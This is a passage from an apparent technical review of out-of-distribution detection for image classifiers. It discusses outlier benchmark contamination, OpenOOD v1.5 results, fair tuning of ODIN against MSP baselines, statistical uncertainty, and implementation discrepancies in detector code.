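| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 |
| NINCO | removed | 16.9 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed | 65.0 |

With the same network and the best detector for each outlier set, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 65.0%. These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose each detector by its test results. The way the new set's images were selected can at least partly explain its difficulty. People had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes while the dataset was being built, so these outliers are probably harder than most that a classifier would encounter. The set's small size can't explain the difficulty, since it adds an uncertainty of less than 3.9 points either way.

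Contamination also means that choosing a detector by its result on Places can favour one that rejects images with known objects. A detector that accepted 95% of the Places images with known objects and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57%. The best detector reached 25.3%, so it must have rejected more than half of the images with known objects.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a mistake in the other direction, in which a class from the training data ends up among the outliers. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, because memos, the supposedly unknown class, were in its training set. Retraining the networks without memos raised AUROC to 91.1%.

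The paper proposes a check for this mistake. It flags outliers that a classifier trained with the correct answers can separate almost perfectly, but on which the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%. In controlled tests, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Of 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which the paper attributes to real difficulty. The standard pairs seem free of this error, but the check does not test for artefacts or known objects in the outlier images.

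Using clean images also doesn't settle how similar the outlier classes should be to the known ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, criticises NINCO and a similar dataset, ImageNet-OOD, for giving researchers no explicit control over this similarity.

### What should count as an outlier?

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as an outlier only if it shows no object from a known class, even in the background. Under this rule, the photograph of the flying fox is in-distribution because it also shows oranges, which are a known class. An operator who wants to identify the main subject could reasonably prefer that the detector flag the photograph.

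Researchers also disagree about whether new photographs of known classes count as outliers. Kazanskii and Kasianov used such photographs from ImageNet-V2 as outliers, while OpenOOD v1.5 includes a separate test that treats the same photographs as in-distribution and checks whether detectors still accept them.

The choice of test outliers can reverse which method looks better. On DomainNet, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID photographs, ODIN flagged 79.9% of the quick drawings of known classes and MSP flagged 21.1%. ODIN therefore does better on these drawings if they count as outliers, but worse if they count as in-distribution, because each flagged drawing is then a false alarm.

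There is a good case for flagging altered images when the classifier is likely to get them wrong, as Gutbrod and colleagues argue for medicine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), an extended version of the position paper with the cat, dog and airplane example, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that many applications would do better to classify such images correctly. For example, a hospital may want a classifier that works on scans from another hospital rather than one that rejects them.

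They also show that detecting new classes can conflict with staying accurate on altered images of known classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a set of auxiliary outliers, which improved its detection of most kinds of new class but reduced its accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that better outlier sets can't fix the underlying problem, which is that detectors based on logits or features don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. Feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis detector, measure whether the network's internal features for the image are far from those of the training images.

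An image can be ambiguous and still be in-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and classifiers tend to be unsure about them. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

An outlier's features can also closely resemble those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

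They estimated the unavoidable error by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers, which no real detector could do. Even with this help, the error (one minus AUROC) on ImageNet-OOD was above 5% for the largest network they tested. They call this error irreducible, but a linear classifier can only find a straight boundary, so a more flexible one might do better.

For each outlier set, they kept only the feature combinations that worked best for the Mahalanobis detector. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best combinations for one set made detection worse on others.

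A one-dimensional example of theirs makes the same point without a network. Suppose the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The logarithm of the ratio between the outlier density and the ID density is

−(x − 2)² / 2 + x² / 2 = 2x − 2

The best detector therefore flags the largest values of x, and its AUROC is 92.1%. A detector that uses the exact ID density, but no information about the outliers, flags values far from zero on either side and reaches 85.5%. If the outliers' mean is −2 instead, the first detector's AUROC drops to 7.9%, while the second's stays at 85.5%. The best detector therefore depends on the outliers even when the ID density is known exactly.

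They report that detectors based on logits do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures. This evidence is less convincing because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the class often shows zebras. Unless those pictures were removed, some of the apparent failures are correct decisions to accept zebras as in-distribution.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds directly to Li and colleagues and mostly agrees with them. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier trained with the correct labels separated the outliers with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no ordinary detector matched it. The paper adds that some failures come from errors in building the benchmark and disappear once those errors are corrected, as happened with the memos.

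Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They argue that no detector can be guaranteed to work on every kind of outlier. A detector can still be useful for a particular kind. On EVA02-L, for example, the best detector missed only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants.

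## What does a fair comparison with a tuned baseline require?

A new detector may beat an old one because it is better, or because its developers tried more settings, tested it on outliers that suit it or ran it on a favourable network. A fair comparison has to rule out the last three explanations.

Yang and colleagues built the first OpenOOD benchmark in 2022 because published results rarely allowed a fair comparison. Some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and papers that used the same dataset could prepare the images differently. Some tests had become so easy that scores exceeded 99%, and further gains meant little.

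### How OpenOOD v1.5 compares detectors

The successor by Zhang and colleagues is the most complete attempt to compare detectors on equal terms. It covers nearly 40 methods, including 20 post-hoc detectors that all run on the same trained networks. It reports standard deviations over three training runs, except on the full ImageNet, where the results come from a single network and the variation between runs is unknown.

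Tuning uses 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and testing uses the other 9,000. For ImageNet, the split is 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing. The validation outliers are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes for the CIFAR benchmarks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet benchmarks. The automatic search picks one setting for the detector to use on all the test outlier sets, whereas the original ODIN had a separate setting for each.

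Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,305 Places365 pictures that overlap with the known classes, and left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets because of their artefacts. They corrected a mistake in the first version, where some methods trained on auxiliary outliers that shared classes with the test outliers. This overlap made detection an ordinary classification task.

Tuning practice still varied in 2026. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps its validation images strictly separate and uses them only for tuning. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on artefacts such as ink marks in skin photographs, searches many settings for every method and reports the best setting for each kind of artefact. This estimates what a detector could achieve if its operator knew the artefact in advance.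 It also favours detectors with many settings, because they have more chances to fit each artefact.

### What the benchmark found for newer detectors

The table gives AUROC in percent for MSP and three newer detectors: ReAct and ASH, which alter the network's features, and the nearest-neighbour detector.

| Training data | Outliers | MSP | ReAct | ASH | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
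| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.03 | 87.11 | 75.27 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.73 | 90.42 | 78.49 | 92.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.27 | 80.77 | 78.20 | 80.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.76 | 80.39 | 80.58 | 82.40 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.34 | 81.87 | 82.38 | 81.57 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.13 | 92.31 | 93.90 | 93.16 |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.02 | 77.38 | 78.17 | 71.10 |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.23 | 93.67 | 95.74 | 90.18 |

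The choice of benchmark can make the same detector look excellent or poor. ASH is 10.5 points better than MSP on ImageNet far-OOD data but 12.8 points worse on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data. The nearest-neighbour detector is the best of the four on CIFAR-10 near-OOD data and the worst on ImageNet near-OOD data.

The newer detectors beat MSP in 10 of the 12 far-OOD comparisons but in only 4 of the 12 near-OOD ones. Li and colleagues write that simple scores such as MSP still tend to give state-of-the-art results. The table supports this for near-OOD data, but not for far-OOD data on ImageNet.

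Of the other 19 post-hoc detectors in the benchmark, only MSP with a calibrated temperature beat plain MSP in all eight rows. Its gains were small, from 0.06 to 2.3 points, and the smallest is well within the variation between training runs. But the temperature can be set without outliers and adds almost no computation, so a new detector should at least have to beat it.

A stronger baseline also makes a method's measured gain smaller. On ImageNet far-OOD data, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points. ASH alters the features and then computes an energy score from them, and the energy score on unaltered features already reaches 89.47%. About 4.2 of the 10.5 points therefore come from using the energy score, and the other 6.3 come from altering the features. On ImageNet near-OOD data, ASH beats MSP by 2.2 points, but by only 1.0 when MSP uses a calibrated temperature.

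### Why rankings change with the data

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) had already found that MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector ranked inconsistently across 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets. They used ResNet-34 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. In their main comparison, they allowed no tuning on outliers and set ODIN to T = 1000 and ε = 0, so their "ODIN" is also MSP with a high temperature.

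The high temperature beat plain MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but its mean AUROC was only 0.1 points higher. It won those 14 by 0.4 to 2.0 points and lost the other two by 1.1 and 6.7 points. The 6.7-point loss was on photographs of celebrities' faces with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The number of wins and the mean give quite different impressions, and neither shows the large loss on faces.

The Mahalanobis detector beat this version of ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the classifiers on only a tenth of the data, it won on just 3. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well.

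They also constructed two small datasets of points in a plane to show that careless experiments aren't the only cause of such reversals. In one, the two known classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier puts its boundary between the two clusters and becomes more confident with distance from it. The outliers are farther from the boundary than any known point, so MSP ranks them all above the ID points and has an AUROC of 0%. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%.

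In the other dataset, the outliers lie between the classes, close to the boundary, and a few stray training points lie in the same area. The classifier has low confidence in its predictions for the outliers, so MSP reaches 100%. The distance detector gets 32.5% because the outliers are close to the stray training points. The classifier labels every known test point correctly in both datasets, so its accuracy can't be used to predict which detector will work.

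### What a wider search did for ODIN

Tajwar and colleagues then tuned ODIN separately on each pair, choosing among four temperatures and eleven values of ε by AUROC on the test data. This deliberately makes the results optimistic. Even so, tuning improved AUROC by at most half a point over the untuned version (T = 1000, ε = 0) on 12 of the 16 pairs.

Most of the total improvement came from three pairs with a CIFAR-100 classifier. AUROC rose from 81.2% to 96.2% on house numbers, from 83.1% to 90.1% on resized TinyImageNet and from 84.7% to 91.5% on resized LSUN. The two resized sets contain the artefacts that Tack and colleagues found, but the house numbers were not produced by the faulty resizing procedure.

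Perturbation produced a gain on house numbers here, but in OpenOOD it lowered AUROC from 81.6% to 74.5% for the same pair of datasets. The two studies' results without perturbation are almost equal. Tajwar and colleagues selected ε = 0.01, while OpenOOD's search included no value above 0.0028. They also changed the temperature from 1000 to 10, but that probably explains little of the gain, because AUROC was 80.7% at T = 1 and 81.2% at T = 1000.

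A larger step may therefore help where a smaller one hurts, although the networks also differ and the two studies may measure ε on different scales. The best step also depended on the amount of training data. For a network trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, the best ε for detecting house numbers was 0.1. At T = 1000, the ε that worked best for the network trained on all the images did very poorly on the network trained on fewer, and vice versa.

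These results favour perturbation, but they don't show that an operator could obtain the gains. Tajwar and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε without outliers, and warned that an arbitrary value above zero can make ODIN worse than MSP.

### Why one network is not enough

Training also affects rankings. Zhang and colleagues ran ASH on ImageNet networks trained with different kinds of data augmentation, which varies the training images. On near-OOD data, ASH led MSP by 2.2 points with ordinary training and by 4.7 with a method called AugMix. On ImageNet-200, ASH trailed MSP by 1.0 points with ordinary training and by 4.8 with RegMixup, which adds blended images to the training data.

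*One Model, Many Behaviors* examines this on a larger scale, with 56 networks that differ only in how they were trained. It uses an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation. Another 21% came from the interaction between network and detector, meaning that some detectors gained and others lost when the network changed. Neither the network nor the detector alone accounted for as much.

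SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but that rank was only 5.15. Several detectors, including ASH, SCALE and ReAct, performed at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. Researchers have usually developed and tested detectors on that network, so *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggests that they have become too specialised for it. Detecting this requires a benchmark with more than one ImageNet network.

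### How fair is OpenOOD itself?

OpenOOD draws its validation outliers from datasets that also supply test outliers. TinyImageNet is one of the two near-OOD test sets for the CIFAR classifiers, and OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets for the ImageNet classifiers. Zhang and colleagues require different classes in validation and test, but the images still share a source and any peculiarities of its selection, sharpness or resizing. Tuning can fit a detector's settings to these peculiarities, but MSP has no settings to tune.

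Mondal and colleagues' results with held-out classes give some idea of whether this matters. If the shared source helps, tuning on held-out classes instead should hurt most on the group of test sets that includes that source, which is near-OOD for CIFAR and far-OOD for ImageNet. It did in 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and benchmark. For example, PLF, a detector with seven settings, lost 3.4 points on ImageNet far-OOD data but gained 1.3 on near-OOD data.

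A benefit from the shared source would explain that pattern, but held-out ImageNet classes may also be poor stand-ins for far-OOD data. Results for each test set, using validation outliers from an unrelated collection, would separate the two explanations. Mondal and colleagues also describe OpenOOD's tuning sets as chosen for their favourable properties, and an operator can't count on having data with those properties.

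Methods also differ in how many settings are searched. Following OpenOOD's procedure, *One Model, Many Behaviors* tries eight settings for ODIN (four temperatures and two values of ε), 42 for GEN, the entropy-like score that PRO used, and one for MSP. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (Regmi, 2026) extends ODIN's list to seven values of ε for some tests, from 0.0014 to 0.0098. Neither list includes zero. The grid suggested in the detectors library is much finer, with temperatures from 0.1 to 1000 in steps of 0.1 and ε from 0 to 0.005 in steps of 0.0001, which gives 510,000 combinations, including plain MSP.

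A detector tested at more settings has more chances to look good by luck. Suppose every setting has a true FPR95 of 30%, and a researcher measures each one on 1,000 outliers. With a fixed threshold, each measurement has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the lowest of several measurements would on average fall below 30% by the following amounts.

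| Search | Settings | Apparent gain by luck |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1 | 0 points |
| ODIN in *One Model, Many Behaviors* | 8 | 2.1 points |
| GEN in *One Model, Many Behaviors* | 42 | 3.2 points |
| ODIN in Tajwar and colleagues | 44 | 3.2 points |
| Original ODIN | 210 | 4.0 points |

These are upper limits because the errors in a real search are far from independent. Neighbouring settings give almost the same scores to the same images. The part of the gain that comes from luck disappears on fresh images, so it doesn't inflate a test result if the researcher chose the setting on separate validation data. It does inflate the result when the search uses the test images, as in Tajwar and colleagues' tuned results.

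### How large must a difference be?

Even without a search, a test result is an estimate. If the threshold is fixed, an FPR95 of 30% measured on 10,000 outliers has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or 0.46 percentage points. A rough 95% interval is 29.1% to 30.9%.

The threshold is itself an estimate. If a researcher sets it on 10,000 ID images, the share of all ID inputs that it accepts has a standard error of about 0.22 points around 95%. This error matters more when more outliers score close to the threshold. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, accepting one more percentage point of ID images would let through about 3.4 more points of outliers. The threshold would then add an error of 0.7 points, raising the total standard error from 0.46 to about 0.9 points.

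Retraining the network can change the AUROC much more than choosing different test images. In Zhang and colleagues' results, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 1.85 points over three runs. With 9,000 ID images and 9,000 outliers, an AUROC of 83% has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, by a standard approximation. The variation between networks is therefore about six times as large, and adding more test images would not reduce it.

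Three runs give only a rough estimate of the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.85 points, the standard error is 1.07 points. Because the standard deviation is also estimated from only three results, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or 4.6 points, on either side of the mean. For ODIN's mean of 82.9%, the interval is 78.3% to 87.5%. MSP's mean of 88.0% lies just outside it, so even a five-point loss barely meets this standard for a clear difference.

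Comparing the detectors network by network can make a small difference much clearer. For example, a researcher might train three networks and measure AUROC on each, with and without a perturbation.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without perturbation | 86.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 2.0 |
| With perturbation | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 88.5 | 2.1 |
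| Difference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The perturbation helped every network by nearly the same amount, so the standard error of the paired difference is only 0.06 points. The average gain is half a point, with a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.75. Calculated only from the means and standard deviations in the first two rows, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the same gain would look like noise. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error if a paper reports only a mean and standard deviation for each detector.

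The same approach works for individual images. Suppose two detectors accept 30% and 29% of the same 10,000 outliers, and that only the first accepts 400 of them and only the second accepts 300. The one-point difference then has a standard error of 0.26 points. The standard error would be 0.64 points if each detector had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 outliers. This calculation treats the thresholds and the network as fixed, so it can't replace repeated training.

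### Do two programs compute the same detector?

Two papers can report results for ODIN with the same T and ε but with different code. The pytorch-ood library, whose default ε is already far from the original, shows how much this can matter. Its default loss function expects log probabilities, takes the entry for the predicted class and reverses its sign. The library gives it the raw logits divided by T instead, so the loss is

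loss = −f_ŷ / T

and its gradient is −∇f_ŷ / T. The perturbation uses only the signs of the gradient entries, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign. Since the final score uses T = 1, the temperature has no effect anywhere, apart from rounding. Someone who tunes T with these defaults will get the same results at every value. Version 0.3.2 of pytorch-ood contains the same code.

At a high temperature, the original ODIN follows the gradient of the top logit minus the average logit. If raising a pixel value raises the top logit at a rate of 1 and the average at a rate of 2, ODIN lowers the pixel while pytorch-ood raises it. Such conflicts should be rare on networks with ordinary weight decay, because their average logit hardly varies. The default ε and the final temperature probably matter more. A user can restore the original gradient by choosing a loss function that includes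 the softmax, but the final score would still use T = 1.

Different code may also explain why Gram, a detector that looks for unusual correlations between a network's features, did worse than MSP in one study and better in another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Gram's AUROC was 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data, well below MSP on both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found Gram among the best detectors, with an average rank of 6.5 out of 21, and MSP much lower. That study used a different version of the code, which follows the original implementation and includes the network's intermediate layers. The study also added very easy outliers, such as handwritten digits, so the code may not explain the whole reversal.

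A simple test catches many such errors. At T = 1 and ε = 0, a correct ODIN implementation must give the same scores as MSP. At T = 1000 and ε = 0, it must rank images almost exactly by the top logit minus the average logit. The pytorch-ood code passes at T = 1 but fails at T = 1000, where it still returns the MSP scores.

Published results can fail a similar test. Tajwar and colleagues' search included T = 1 and ε = 0, so the tuned ODIN should never have a lower AUROC than MSP on the data used for tuning. Yet with the CIFAR-10 classifiers, ODIN scored lower than MSP on both CIFAR-100 (85.8% against 86.7%) and faces (72.5% against 74.3%). The figures are averages over three runs, so one possible cause is that settings chosen in one run were reused in the others. Another possible cause is a difference in code.

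### A procedure for testing a perturbation

The following steps would make a comparison between a perturbation method and a tuned baseline much easier to trust.

1. **Use the same networks for every detector.** Train at least three copies from different random starting points, and preferably more. Include several training recipes, because a detector that suits one may fail on another.

2. **Separate the data by source as well as by class.** Take the validation outliers from a collection that supplies no test outliers, and remove pictures of known classes from both. Repeat the tuning with a second validation set to see whether the chosen settings and the ranking change.

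3. **Put T = 1 and ε = 0 in every grid.** The method then contains its own baseline and can't do worse than it on the validation data. If it still does worse on the test data, the tuning did not carry over to the new outliers. The grid also needs values well below 0.0014, since Liang and colleagues found best values of 0.0002 or less for held-out classes, and some well above it, since Tajwar and colleagues found gains at 0.01.

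4. **Tune the baselines with equal effort.** Give temperature-scaled MSP and the energy score as many settings as the new method, and include the maximum logit, which has none. Choose the best of these simple scores on the same validation data and with the same measure. This is cheap, because a researcher can store the logits once and try any number of temperatures without running the network again.

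5. **Turn off the perturbation and change nothing else.** The difference between the two results is the effect of the perturbation at that temperature. Then choose the temperature again with ε fixed at 0, because the best temperature may be different without a perturbation. This second comparison shows whether the perturbation is worth having at all. A method can pass the first test and fail the second if its chosen temperature works well only with a perturbation.

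6. **Fix the settings before the test and report every outlier set.** Give both AUROC and FPR95, state which inputs count as positive, and list the chosen T and ε with the scale on which the code applies ε. A mean can hide a large loss on one kind of outlier, as it did with the faces.

7. **Report the difference for each network.** Give the mean difference and its interval, not just two separate means. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not established a gain, although it may have been too small to detect one.

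8. **Count the cost of tuning and of use.** For each validation image, the original ODIN search needs about 201 forward passes and 10 backward passes, even if the program reuses each gradient for every ε. Tuning the temperature alone needs one forward pass. Add the extra passes that the perturbation needs for every image once the detector is in use.

Few papers report how much time and memory a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues timed their detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some took orders of magnitude longer than others. They also note that detectors such as nearest neighbour need extra memory to store the features of the training images. An operator with a fixed amount of computing time could spend the time ODIN needs on a larger classifier or on averaging several networks, so comparing detectors at equal computation might favour a different one than comparing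 them at equal search effort.
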